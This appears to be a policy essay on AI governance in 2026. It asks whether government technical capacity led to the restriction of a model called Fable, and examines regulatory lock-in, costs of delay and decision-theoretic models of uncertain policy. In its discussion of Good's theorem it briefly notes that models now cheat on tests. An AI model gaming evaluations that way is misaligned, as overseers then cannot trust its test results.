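John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, blames a lack of capacity instead. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) argues that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built to do either. Without these, a government cannot tell a new danger from an old weakness in a more powerful model. As of mid-July, the government had still published no official notice of what had triggered the restrictions or what had ended them. Bailey wants a stronger CAISI, with a direct connection to the security agencies, and clear rules about who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. Some bills before Congress would supply such rules.

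The state of other agencies supports this view. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the staff of the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Yet the executive order made CISA one of the three agencies assigned to design the tests. CSIS noticed a similar pattern in the order, which puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearing house for software flaws while agencies with more technical knowledge mostly advise.

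But a shortage of experts cannot be the whole explanation, and the government seems to have lacked procedure more than knowledge. It already had people who knew Fable well. It had helped test the model's safeguards before release, and CAISI was able to assess the repairs once officials involved it. No rule required anyone to ask these people about Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter, and nobody has shown that anyone did. If nobody asked, ten more engineers would not have changed the decision, but a requirement to get a written assessment first might have.

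Sceptics can also cite Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cybersecurity in Trump's first White House and is sympathetic to the administration's change of course. Kelly told CyberScoop (*Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*) that officials had gone through "an education" about the dangers over 19 months. On this account, officials became readier to intervene because they learned more. That supports half of the disputed claim, but it doesn't show that they intervened unwisely. Kelly saw merit in the administration's position, though not much clarity.

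### What one year can show about cause

Both views may give too much weight to expertise. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic in February without any technical assessment, so the June order could have been further punishment. Allies of the administration denied that the earlier dispute influenced the order. Their best evidence is that OpenAI also faced restrictions, which revenge alone would not explain, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in the middle of the Anthropic dispute. But officials approached OpenAI before its launch and discussed terms, whereas they gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The companies also behaved differently, since OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release for some time and agreed to what it asked. We cannot tell from this one comparison whether officials favoured OpenAI or rewarded it for cooperating.

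The year's events also fit both predictions from May, the one about licensing that Sacks passed on and Frazier and Rozenshtein's about overreach, so they do little to decide whether capacity or ignorance invites coercion. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and that a year like 2026 had a 60 per cent chance of happening if capacity invites coercion and a 50 per cent chance if ignorance does. (Both numbers are invented.) The reader should then raise the probability of the first explanation only from 50 to about 55 per cent, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) is roughly 0.55.

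Coercion may also have increased the government's capacity. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. Some of this cooperation already existed, but the company described much of it as an expansion. In a few years, a researcher might find that the governments with the best access to AI models are also the ones that control companies most tightly. That would look like proof of the sceptics' claim even if the control had come first.

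UK AISI is much larger than CAISI and also helped to test Fable, yet Britain did not order the model's withdrawal. This is evidence against the simple version of the claim, that technical staff are enough to produce coercion. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where a capable agency would serve a president with far more power over the leading companies, most of which are American.

Some documents would help more than further comparisons. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of the House asked the department on 18 June for the legal authority and factual basis of its own letter, and for an explanation of the technical evaluation behind it. The date of that evaluation matters most. If government testers examined the jailbreak before the department sent its letter and reported a danger specific to Fable,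 then capacity did lead to coercion, perhaps with good reason. If no evaluation existed until the models were offline, officials acted first and looked for evidence afterwards.

The results of the government's tests before Fable's launch would show whether officials had ignored a favourable assessment from their own experts. Any request for controls that the NSA made before 9 June would show whether the agency was worried about what the model could do, who had access to it, or the company. CAISI's reports from late June would settle whether it thought the original safeguards were adequate.

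The August framework would show what kind of system the government has built since. If officials must decide within 30 days, give reasons and let the company release its model when the time runs out, the system is close to the voluntary review the order described. If they can extend the period or withhold approval without giving a reason, it is in effect a licence. Parts of these documents describe weaknesses in software, and the government has good grounds for keeping those parts secret. But it could publish the rules for approving a model, the dates of the tests and the names of the agencies that ran them without helping hackers.

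## Do early rules lock in, and what do they delay?

A later president could revoke the August framework with a signature, whatever it contains. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) recounts how President Trump did this to Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The order was less than fifteen months old. Acts of Congress are much harder to undo, and one of the main arguments against regulating AI early is that a law written before people understand the technology may still be in force decades after they do.

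### How long laws last

Some of the best evidence comes from American state referendums. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. It uses only close votes because popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive, which would distort a comparison of all proposals. Whether a proposal gets 49.9 or 50.1 per cent is mostly luck, so narrow winners and losers should otherwise be alike. The data cover more than 800 state policies since 1900. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed.

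A narrow win therefore still made a difference of about 40 percentage points a century later. The pattern was much the same for important and trivial policies, and similar in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

Freitas-Groff found that fading attention best fit the evidence on why such laws persist. After the vote, voters and politicians turn to other things, and nobody gets around to repealing the law. People usually credit interests instead. Repeal needs majorities in two chambers and often the president's agreement, companies that have paid to comply want their competitors to pay too, and agencies defend the laws that justify their budgets. But Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build up their own support over time.

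This is mildly reassuring about AI, because policies persisted less when they affected many people or got a lot of news coverage before the vote. Bills that failed in Congress also often passed later in a weaker form. The headline provisions of an AI law will probably get plenty of attention, so the parts most likely to stay in force after they stop being useful are the obscure ones, such as a definition that few people besides compliance lawyers read.

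Officials can also make a law more rigid than legislators intended. Pahlka (2024), in an essay also published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Federal Information Security Management Act. The act offers government software teams a menu of some 300 security controls, from which they should pick the ones that suit their project. In practice, agencies routinely make teams implement all 300, which can add months or even years. Several layers of managers have to approve each launch, and most cannot judge which controls matter. A manager who lets a team skip some controls may be blamed for a later break-in, so it is safer for the manager to insist on all of them. Pahlka argues that this makes the software less secure, because the checklist takes up time the team could have spent on testing.

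Pahlka's essay relies on anecdotes, and it concerns the government's own software rather than rules for companies. But an AI regulator that had to approve companies' safety plans could easily behave the same way. Pahlka recommends more competent staff, since a manager who understands the controls can safely agree to drop some. That supports spending on skilled staff, though rigid hiring rules can waste the money. In 2017 the researcher Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied for a job there and failed the first screening because the personnel officer did not recognise the programming tools on Cable's CV as relevant experience.

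### Definitions that went out of date

Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of bad forecasting. Congress feared that digital tape would let people make endless perfect copies of albums. The act made manufacturers pay a small royalty on each digital audio recorder and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. It covered only devices meant mainly for recording music, so it left out the personal computer. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover the player, partly because it took its files from a computer.

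The act is still in force. In 2014 a group representing musicians and record companies used it to sue Ford and General Motors over car stereos that stored copies of CDs, and an appeals court did not reject the claim until 2020. Yet the act seems to have done little damage, because the market moved to devices that its narrow definition did not cover. This also made the act obsolete. If Congress had covered every machine that could copy sound, the act would have stayed useful against copying for longer, but every personal computer might have needed copy controls and a royalty payment. Legislators who define "frontier model" face the same trade-off.

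California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations costing more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million.

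DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is nearly the right one for judging SB 1047's threshold, because the bill also counted only the market price of the computing used for training. By that measure, V3 would have cost about an eighteenth of the limit. Many people objected that the figure was misleading, and it is far too low as the cost of becoming able to build such a model. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and its technical report stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips, on which the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the company had spent more than $500 million.

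It would also have fallen below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A standard approximation of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (piece of text), times the number of tokens in its training data. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

This doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong in 2024. SB 1047 was meant for catastrophic dangers, and nobody has shown that V3 posed any. The threshold would also still have caught the largest models, which were the most likely to have new abilities. The worse flaw was that part of the threshold was hard to change. A state agency could have revised the computing figure from 2027, but the $100 million training cost was fixed in the statute, so lowering it would have taken another law. SB 53 dropped the training-cost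 test. It also requires the state's technology department to advise each year on whether the law's definitions need updating, though the quality of that advice will depend on how well the department understands AI.

### Europe's moving timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which works for a program that screens job applications but not for a model with many possible uses. The Council and the Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. If the EU had passed the original draft within a year, its new law would have had no chapter on such models when ChatGPT appeared, so the slower process helped in this case.

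Critics think the final text will also become outdated. Nabil (2025), in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, written for an American taxpayers' group, objects to the Act's broad definition of AI and its list of high-risk uses. An online English test, for instance, might have to meet the same standards as software for medical diagnosis. Nabil prefers the British approach, in which existing regulators apply general principles to their own industries. The list is less rigid than this suggests, because the Act exempts some narrow tasks and lets the Commission add or remove uses without a new law. But the Commission needs staff who can tell which uses have become risky, and it has been short of them.

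In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The EU had asked its standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the requirements before the standards were ready.

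The EU amended its AI law within two years of publishing it, which is quick, but it changed the dates much more than the content. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The amendment also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release about the vote on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban may well be a good rule, but it shows that legislators who reopen a law to simplify it can also add to it.

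### How America deregulated its airlines

Governments sometimes abolish whole systems of regulation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what price. Congress ended these controls in 1978, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep them. The board closed a few years later. Federal rules on aircraft safety stayed in place.

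Two things helped the reformers. First, the board had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines in California and Texas were charging roughly half as much as the regulated ones for journeys of similar length, so anyone could see how much the rules raised fares. Second, Alfred Kahn, an economist who knew the industry well, became the board's chairman in 1977 and began loosening the rules before Congress acted. His chairmanship is a good example of expertise reducing regulation, and it counts against the idea that agencies always defend their powers.

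But it took forty years. AI law might also lack a comparison like the one California and Texas provided, particularly if a single federal law replaces state laws.

### Lock-in without regulation

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare developers fifty different sets of rules, but the bill contained no national rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

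If the ban had passed, California and New York could not have enforced their transparency laws until 2035, however AI developed, unless Congress lifted it sooner. People who oppose early rules because AI is unpredictable have the same reason to oppose a ten-year ban on state rules. The ban lost by a lopsided vote, but Koonin notes that the administration still issued an order in December 2025 seeking to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 urged Congress to set a uniform national standard.

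A decision not to regulate can last as long as a ban. In Freitas-Groff's data, more than 60 per cent of the proposals that barely failed were still not in force a century later. The referendums suggest that governments often don't regulate later, although advocates of waiting often assume that they always can. Persistence therefore makes the first decision more important, whichever way it goes, and isn't a reason to favour waiting as such.

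### What data-protection law cost Europe

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) closely because it took full effect on a single day, 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires companies to protect it, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47 per cent. Developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its development cost. GDPR raised the cost, because developers had to pay for legal advice and data-protection officers, and lowered the revenue, because it restricted targeted advertising. For example, an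 app expected to cost €50,000 and earn €60,000 would no longer be worth building if GDPR raised its cost to €57,000 and cut its revenue to €55,000.

Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so they abandoned some good ideas along with the bad ones, which makes the loss larger. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study. Janßen and colleagues used these results in a model of the app market and estimated that the law would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent.

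The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so almost no apps were unaffected. The study instead compares the store before and after the law, and anything else that changed in the app business in mid-2018 could distort the result. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided against launching one. These figures suggest a smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps, but the survey missed developers who had gone out of business. The 32 per cent figure also leaves out the value of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although they had already been becoming less so before it.

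Venture investment also fell. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared European start-ups with American ones from 2014 to 2019. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent after the law took effect. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 per cent, though that drop could have been chance. American investors became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, which partly made up for the drop.

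The comparison may exaggerate the loss. If an American fund invests in Boston instead of Berlin because of the law, the European total falls by one and the American total rises by one, so the gap grows by two. The study also covers only about a year and a half under the new rules, and two of its authors had support from a group called Data Catalyst. Still, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors, found effects in the same direction, though they were much weaker between the law's passage in 2016 and its start in 2018. Uncertainty was part of the problem, because start-ups often depend on how large platforms comply, and many platforms explained their plans only around the day the law took effect. A regulator with enough competent staff to publish clear guidance a year earlier might have prevented some of the damage.

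The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, has tried to estimate some of the harm that the law prevented. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) looked at the rule that companies must tell people when their data has leaked. Such notices reduce identity theft by 2.5 to 6.1 per cent, according to the research it cites. CNIL calculated that this had saved between €585 million and €1.4 billion across the EU since 2018, or about €1.30 to €3.10 per resident, and that 82 per cent of the benefit went to companies. A regulator has an interest in finding that the law it enforces works, but the estimate covers only one provision and one crime, so the full benefit is probably larger. The estimate can't be subtracted from the losses in apps and investment, because the studies measure different things and nobody has put a convincing price on privacy itself.

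### Deaths from forgone nuclear power

Estimates for nuclear power are far larger and less certain. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that construction of nuclear plants slowed sharply and permanently after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mostly in democracies. They used satellite measurements to estimate how much nuclear plants reduce air pollution, and a standard formula to convert pollution into lost years of life. They estimate that the slowdown has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

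They warn against taking these numbers literally, and a rough check shows why. Over 38 years, 141 million years of life is 3.7 million a year. If each early death takes away about ten years of life, that is 370,000 American deaths a year. But a 2010 National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Even if the slowdown kept several hundred reactors from being built, the two estimates would be far apart. The slowdown probably caused many deaths, but the estimate of 141 million years could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

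Makarin and colleagues also cannot say how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented, which is the main gap in any argument that the world was too cautious about nuclear power. But one of their findings suggests that the caution undid some of its own safety benefit. Because utilities built few new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents.

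Regulation was only one cause. American regulators take six to seven years to approve a nuclear plant, and changing requirements during construction have raised costs. But the paper puts more weight on fossil-fuel companies and British mining unions, whose political allies turned more strongly against nuclear power after the disaster frightened the public. This looks more like the panic that Winter and Bullock fear than like a premature law that nobody could repeal.

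The estimate for Japan is smaller but much cleaner. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the country shut down all its reactors within 14 months and imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but by only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these differences to study how higher electricity prices affect health. Households used less electricity, especially in winter, and more people died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths.

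Scientists expect radiation from the accident to cause about 130 deaths. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute summary of the same research, reports an estimated 1,232 more deaths from the evacuation. So the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident. But a Japanese minister in 2011 needed to compare the deaths from a shutdown with the deaths from further accidents if the reactors kept running in an earthquake zone. A short closure for inspections might have been sensible even if a closure of several years was not.

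### Drugs that came late

The strictest period of American drug law followed a regulatory success. In 1960 a new reviewer at the FDA, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

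The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after this law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The dispute is mainly about whether the missing drugs were useful. Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so some fall in the total was to be expected if the law worked. The number of new drugs was also falling in countries without such a law.

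In a 1985 article for the libertarian *Cato Journal*, Dale Gieringer estimated that slow approval caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented 5,000 to 10,000. The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on a few important medicines, such as the heart drugs called beta blockers, that reached Americans years after Europeans. The foreign countries regulated drugs too, so this is an estimate about the margin. It suggests that America was too strict by the standards of the time, but it isn't evidence against testing drugs. The gains from faster reviews after 1992, when the FDA could afford more staff, also suggest that America had been too strict.

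Kelsey's refusal is probably the best case on record for hiring one more good expert. Her refusal worked because the law let the FDA withhold approval, a power Britain's AI testers lack.

### How much of this applies to capacity

Rules and government orders delayed or prevented apps, reactors and medicines by raising their cost, forbidding them, or making people wait for permission. Hiring engineers to study AI does none of these things. Requiring reports to an agency doesn't either, unless someone must approve the reports before work can continue, as with environmental reviews.

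Requiring approval before release can cost far more than requiring a safety report. Suppose a new model would bring its users $5 million in benefits a day. (All the numbers here are invented.) A 30-day wait for approval then costs them $150 million, before counting the models that developers never finish because they doubt they would get approval. A safety report that takes ten people a month might cost the developer $200,000. The wait can still be worth it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of preventing $20 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $200 million. But an approval requirement needs a much larger benefit than a reporting duty to justify its cost, so it has to prevent real disasters.

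The limited European evidence fits this. The duty to notify people of data leaks is an information duty with a measured benefit. None of the studies of apps or investment isolates its cost, but the German developers complained mostly about administration, legal advice and lost advertising revenue, which come largely from other parts of the law. There is no comparable measurement for AI yet. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the GDPR studies needed more than a year of data from after that law took effect.

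Capacity also seems to lock in less than law does. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades, but never repealed the statute that created the office. If AI agencies lose their experts while their rules remain, officials will have to apply old rules without anyone who remembers the reasons for them. Pahlka's account of the 300 security controls suggests how they would do it. People worried about rigid regulation therefore have a reason to fund expertise for as long as the rules last.

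All this assumes that capacity does not make approval requirements more likely, which the events of 2026 in the United States left unresolved.

### Whether rules raise trust

There is little evidence that early rules speed up a technology's adoption by making people trust it, as supporters often argue. If GDPR had greatly increased Europeans' trust in apps, Europeans should have used apps more. The average app launched after the law did get more use, but Janßen and colleagues explain this by cost, since only apps likely to attract many users were still worth building. Their model predicts that total use will fall by about 31 per cent. CNIL's estimate does include the effect of identity theft on victims' trust in online shopping, so a rule that prevents theft may keep some people shopping online, but that is a small part of the economy.

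Surveys show that people want rules for AI, but this doesn't mean they would use AI more once it had them. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, about 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Two thirds already used it regularly, although fewer than half were willing to trust it. People might use it for more serious things, such as medical advice, if they trusted it more.

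A better reason to think that safety rules can help an industry is that they might prevent a disaster. Egan and colleagues warn that a disaster could set AI back as Chernobyl set back nuclear power, even in countries with different reactors and much stricter regulators. Preventing one could benefit AI companies and their customers more than decades of slightly higher trust.

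## How to reason when the sign is uncertain

A mathematical result seems to support the belief that better-informed governments decide better. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can get free information before making a decision should never expect to do worse by taking it. The result is named after Good, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher.

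True information can mislead, so the theorem is less obvious than it sounds. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to them. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they would stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got indoors.

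Good's theorem is about what they should expect before they learn anything. There is a two-thirds chance they will hear that it is dry and go on an outing worth 10 on average, and a one-third chance they will hear that it is raining and spend an evening indoors worth 8. The expected value is about 9.3, compared with 8 if they decide without finding out.

The proof assumes that people interpret the information correctly. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a gambler misinterprets it and does worse every time than without it. A pointer stands at one of four positions in a circle, and an instrument shows the true position and its two neighbours. The gambler can bet on an odd or an even position, winning 4 or losing 6, and without the instrument would sensibly refuse. If the pointer is at 1, the instrument shows "4, 1 or 2". Two of those are even, so the gambler bets on even and loses. The gambler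 loses in the same way at every other position. A gambler who asked how the instrument worked would realise that the middle number is always right. Officials who read a test score without asking how the testers got it run a similar risk, especially now that models cheat on tests.

### When other people decide or respond

Good's theorem covers only the value of information to the person who uses it. Suppose a minister dislikes an AI company but needs a pretext to act against it. Government testers have a one-in-five chance of finding a harmless flaw in the company's new model, which the minister would use as grounds to keep the model off the market. Blocking the model would be worth 1 to the minister and −10 to the public. The tests then raise the minister's expected value by 0.2, consistent with the theorem, but lower the public's by 2. Information helps officials achieve their goals, so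 its value to everyone else depends on what those goals are.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because of what someone else has learned. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it warned defenders about a danger, but it also told competitors how capable its new model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. A laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous ability, and can publish a warning or keep quiet. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival also sees it and decides whether to speed up its research. The proven danger makes rushing riskier for the rival too. But advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous abilities, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead.

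Advanced laboratories lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they publish warnings less often. This makes each warning weaker evidence of progress, and over a wide range of conditions the rival speeds up after only some of them. If a government pays laboratories to publish warnings, then within that range, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from a warning doubles the number of warnings. It also doubles the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so warnings make the rival speed up four times as often. The average progress of the laboratories that publish does not change, so an official who looked only at the warnings would miss this effect.

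Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if that lower risk is the laboratory's only reward. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it publishes only when the defenders' work outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A large subsidy can undo this benefit by paying for warnings that do more harm than good. A legal duty to publish every such finding would remove the laboratory's choice. Defenders would then hear about every danger, but in Ding's model, if the rival speeds up after any voluntary warnings, it would speed up after every mandatory one.

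Nobody has shown that the Mythos announcement changed a competitor's plans, but AI companies do respond to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that such news also affects safety. People played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. The players had much less to lose than a company does, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies.

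### A simple model

A formula can show what the value of a little more governance depends on:

*change in value* = *p* × Δ*h* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*f* × *C* − Δ*m* × *M* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that AI poses a danger that governments need to act against, and *L* is the loss they avert if they do. Δ*h* is the change in the chance that they act when they need to. Δ*f* is the change in the chance that they act when there is no such danger, and *C* is the loss from such a false alarm, mostly from delayed benefits. Δ*m* is the change in the chance that someone misuses the new capacity or authority, *M* is the harm from misuse, and *k* is the direct cost of the measure.

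Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 1,000, *C* is 100 and *k* is zero, and that a measure makes governments 10 percentage points more likely to act on a real danger. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The gain from acting on real dangers is 0.1 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 10. If officials' better knowledge also makes false alarms 5 points less likely, that adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, for a total of +14.5. But if the measure instead makes officials more easily alarmed, and false alarms become 15 points more likely, that subtracts 0.9 × 0.15 × 100 = 13.5, for a total of −3.5.

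Small disagreements can therefore reverse the sign. In the case with more false alarms, the total turns positive once *p* exceeds 13 per cent. Two experts who put *p* at 10 and 15 per cent would disagree about whether the measure did good, even if they agreed about everything else.

The result is even more sensitive to misuse. If misuse would do as much harm as the catastrophe, so that *M* is also 1,000, then the measure worth +14.5 does net harm once it raises the chance of misuse by more than 1.45 percentage points. No study could detect such a small change in how future governments behave.

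Catching more dangers can make false alarms rarer or more common, depending on how it is done. A smoke alarm with a better sensor detects more fires and goes off less often over burnt toast. Turning up the sensitivity of an old alarm also detects more fires, but makes it go off more often over toast. People who want to hire testers expect them to work like a better sensor, but a frightened minister, or an agency whose budget grows when it finds dangers, may instead require less evidence before declaring a danger.

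A single new tester would change these chances by far less than 10 points. Dividing the changes by a thousand shrinks the result but doesn't change its sign, as long as the tester's salary is negligible compared with the stakes. A larger omission is how rivals would respond. If publishing a test result starts a race that raises *p* by one percentage point, and governments would miss half of such dangers, the extra expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. That would cancel about a third of the +14.5.

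The four positions imply different numbers. Winter and Bullock expect a capable government to catch more dangers and raise fewer false alarms. They think misuse is unlikely, so they would put Δ*m* close to zero, and they regard *k* as trivial. Sceptics of the state think Δ*m* is large enough to outweigh the rest. Tabarrok might also put Δ*h* near zero, because officials have little reason to care about a global catastrophe.

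Advocates of waiting put a high value on *C*, since it includes benefits that nobody has foreseen. If *C* is 500 instead of 100, the value of the measure that increases false alarms falls from −3.5 to −57.5, while the value of the measure that reduces them rises from +14.5 to +32.5. So someone who cares a lot about innovation has more reason than most to pay for testers who can recognise a harmless model, which may be why Ball supports government testing.

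For MIRI and others who expect catastrophe, *p* is close to 1, so false alarms hardly matter. At *p* = 0.9, a 15-point increase in false alarms lowers the expected value by only 1.5, while a 2-point improvement in catching dangers raises it by 18. They doubt that knowledge without authority achieves even that improvement. If a reporting law lets legislators postpone a real limit, Δ*h* is negative, and a 2-point fall would lower the expected value by 18.

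### Option value

Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their options open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the source of economists' theory of what that is worth. For example, a government might be deciding whether to build on a forest that nobody could later restore. The buildings would be worth 60. The forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth 50 on average and the government should build. But if the government can wait until it knows the forest's value, it will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. Ignoring the cost of the delay, the option to wait is worth 20 more than the 60 from building now.

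Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value is never negative. For two choices worth *X* and *Y*, it equals E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]), where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is at least as large as the second because making the best choice in each case is at least as good, on average, as making the choice that looks best in advance. Good's theorem holds for the same reason.

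CGO's *Regulatory real options* points out that rules are hard to reverse too, so the argument can also favour delaying regulation. Either way, waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something in the meantime, a condition included in the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. This is a good argument for capacity that should persuade even people who want to delay regulation, because a government that waits without any testers accepts the harms of delay and learns little.

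The proof fails when someone else makes the later choice. Suppose the government waits, and its successor is close to a timber company that wants the forest only if it is valuable. The successor fells a valuable forest, which leaves the public with buildings worth 60, and preserves a worthless one, which leaves the public with nothing. The public gets 30 on average, compared with 60 from building at once, so the option to wait is worth −30. If the successor might instead be public-spirited and deliver 80 on average, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of that exceeds 60 per cent.

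*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the argument that humanity should make sure it survives because later generations can always choose extinction if the future looks bad. It argues that in the worst futures, the people in charge would be least able or willing to make that choice. One commenter wrote that option value also brings "option disvalue", and another wrote that the argument works best for someone whose own options stay open.

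An emergency power over AI companies passes to every later president, including those its creators would trust least. Giving the power to an independent agency may not help. A reader of AI Frontiers pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress designed the commission to be bipartisan. A testing laboratory also passes to the next president, who can do less harm with it because it cannot forbid anything by itself.

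### Cluelessness

Perhaps no number can be justified for some of these quantities. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the worry that nobody can tell which of two acts will have better consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts with an easy case. Helping an old lady across the road could set off a chain of accidents that leads to an extra dictator next century, but so could not helping her. The two stories are equally plausible, so they cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

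Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, protecting children from malaria also affects population size, and there are serious arguments about whether that is good or bad. Greaves thinks large government decisions often have this structure, and increasing AI capacity in government seems to have it too. It might prevent a panic and it might help a president coerce companies. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

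Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person may hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If Δ*f* could be anything from −0.05 to +0.15, the measure in the example is worth anything from +14.5 to −3.5. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, an act is acceptable unless some alternative does better across the whole range, so paying for the measure and refusing to pay are both acceptable.

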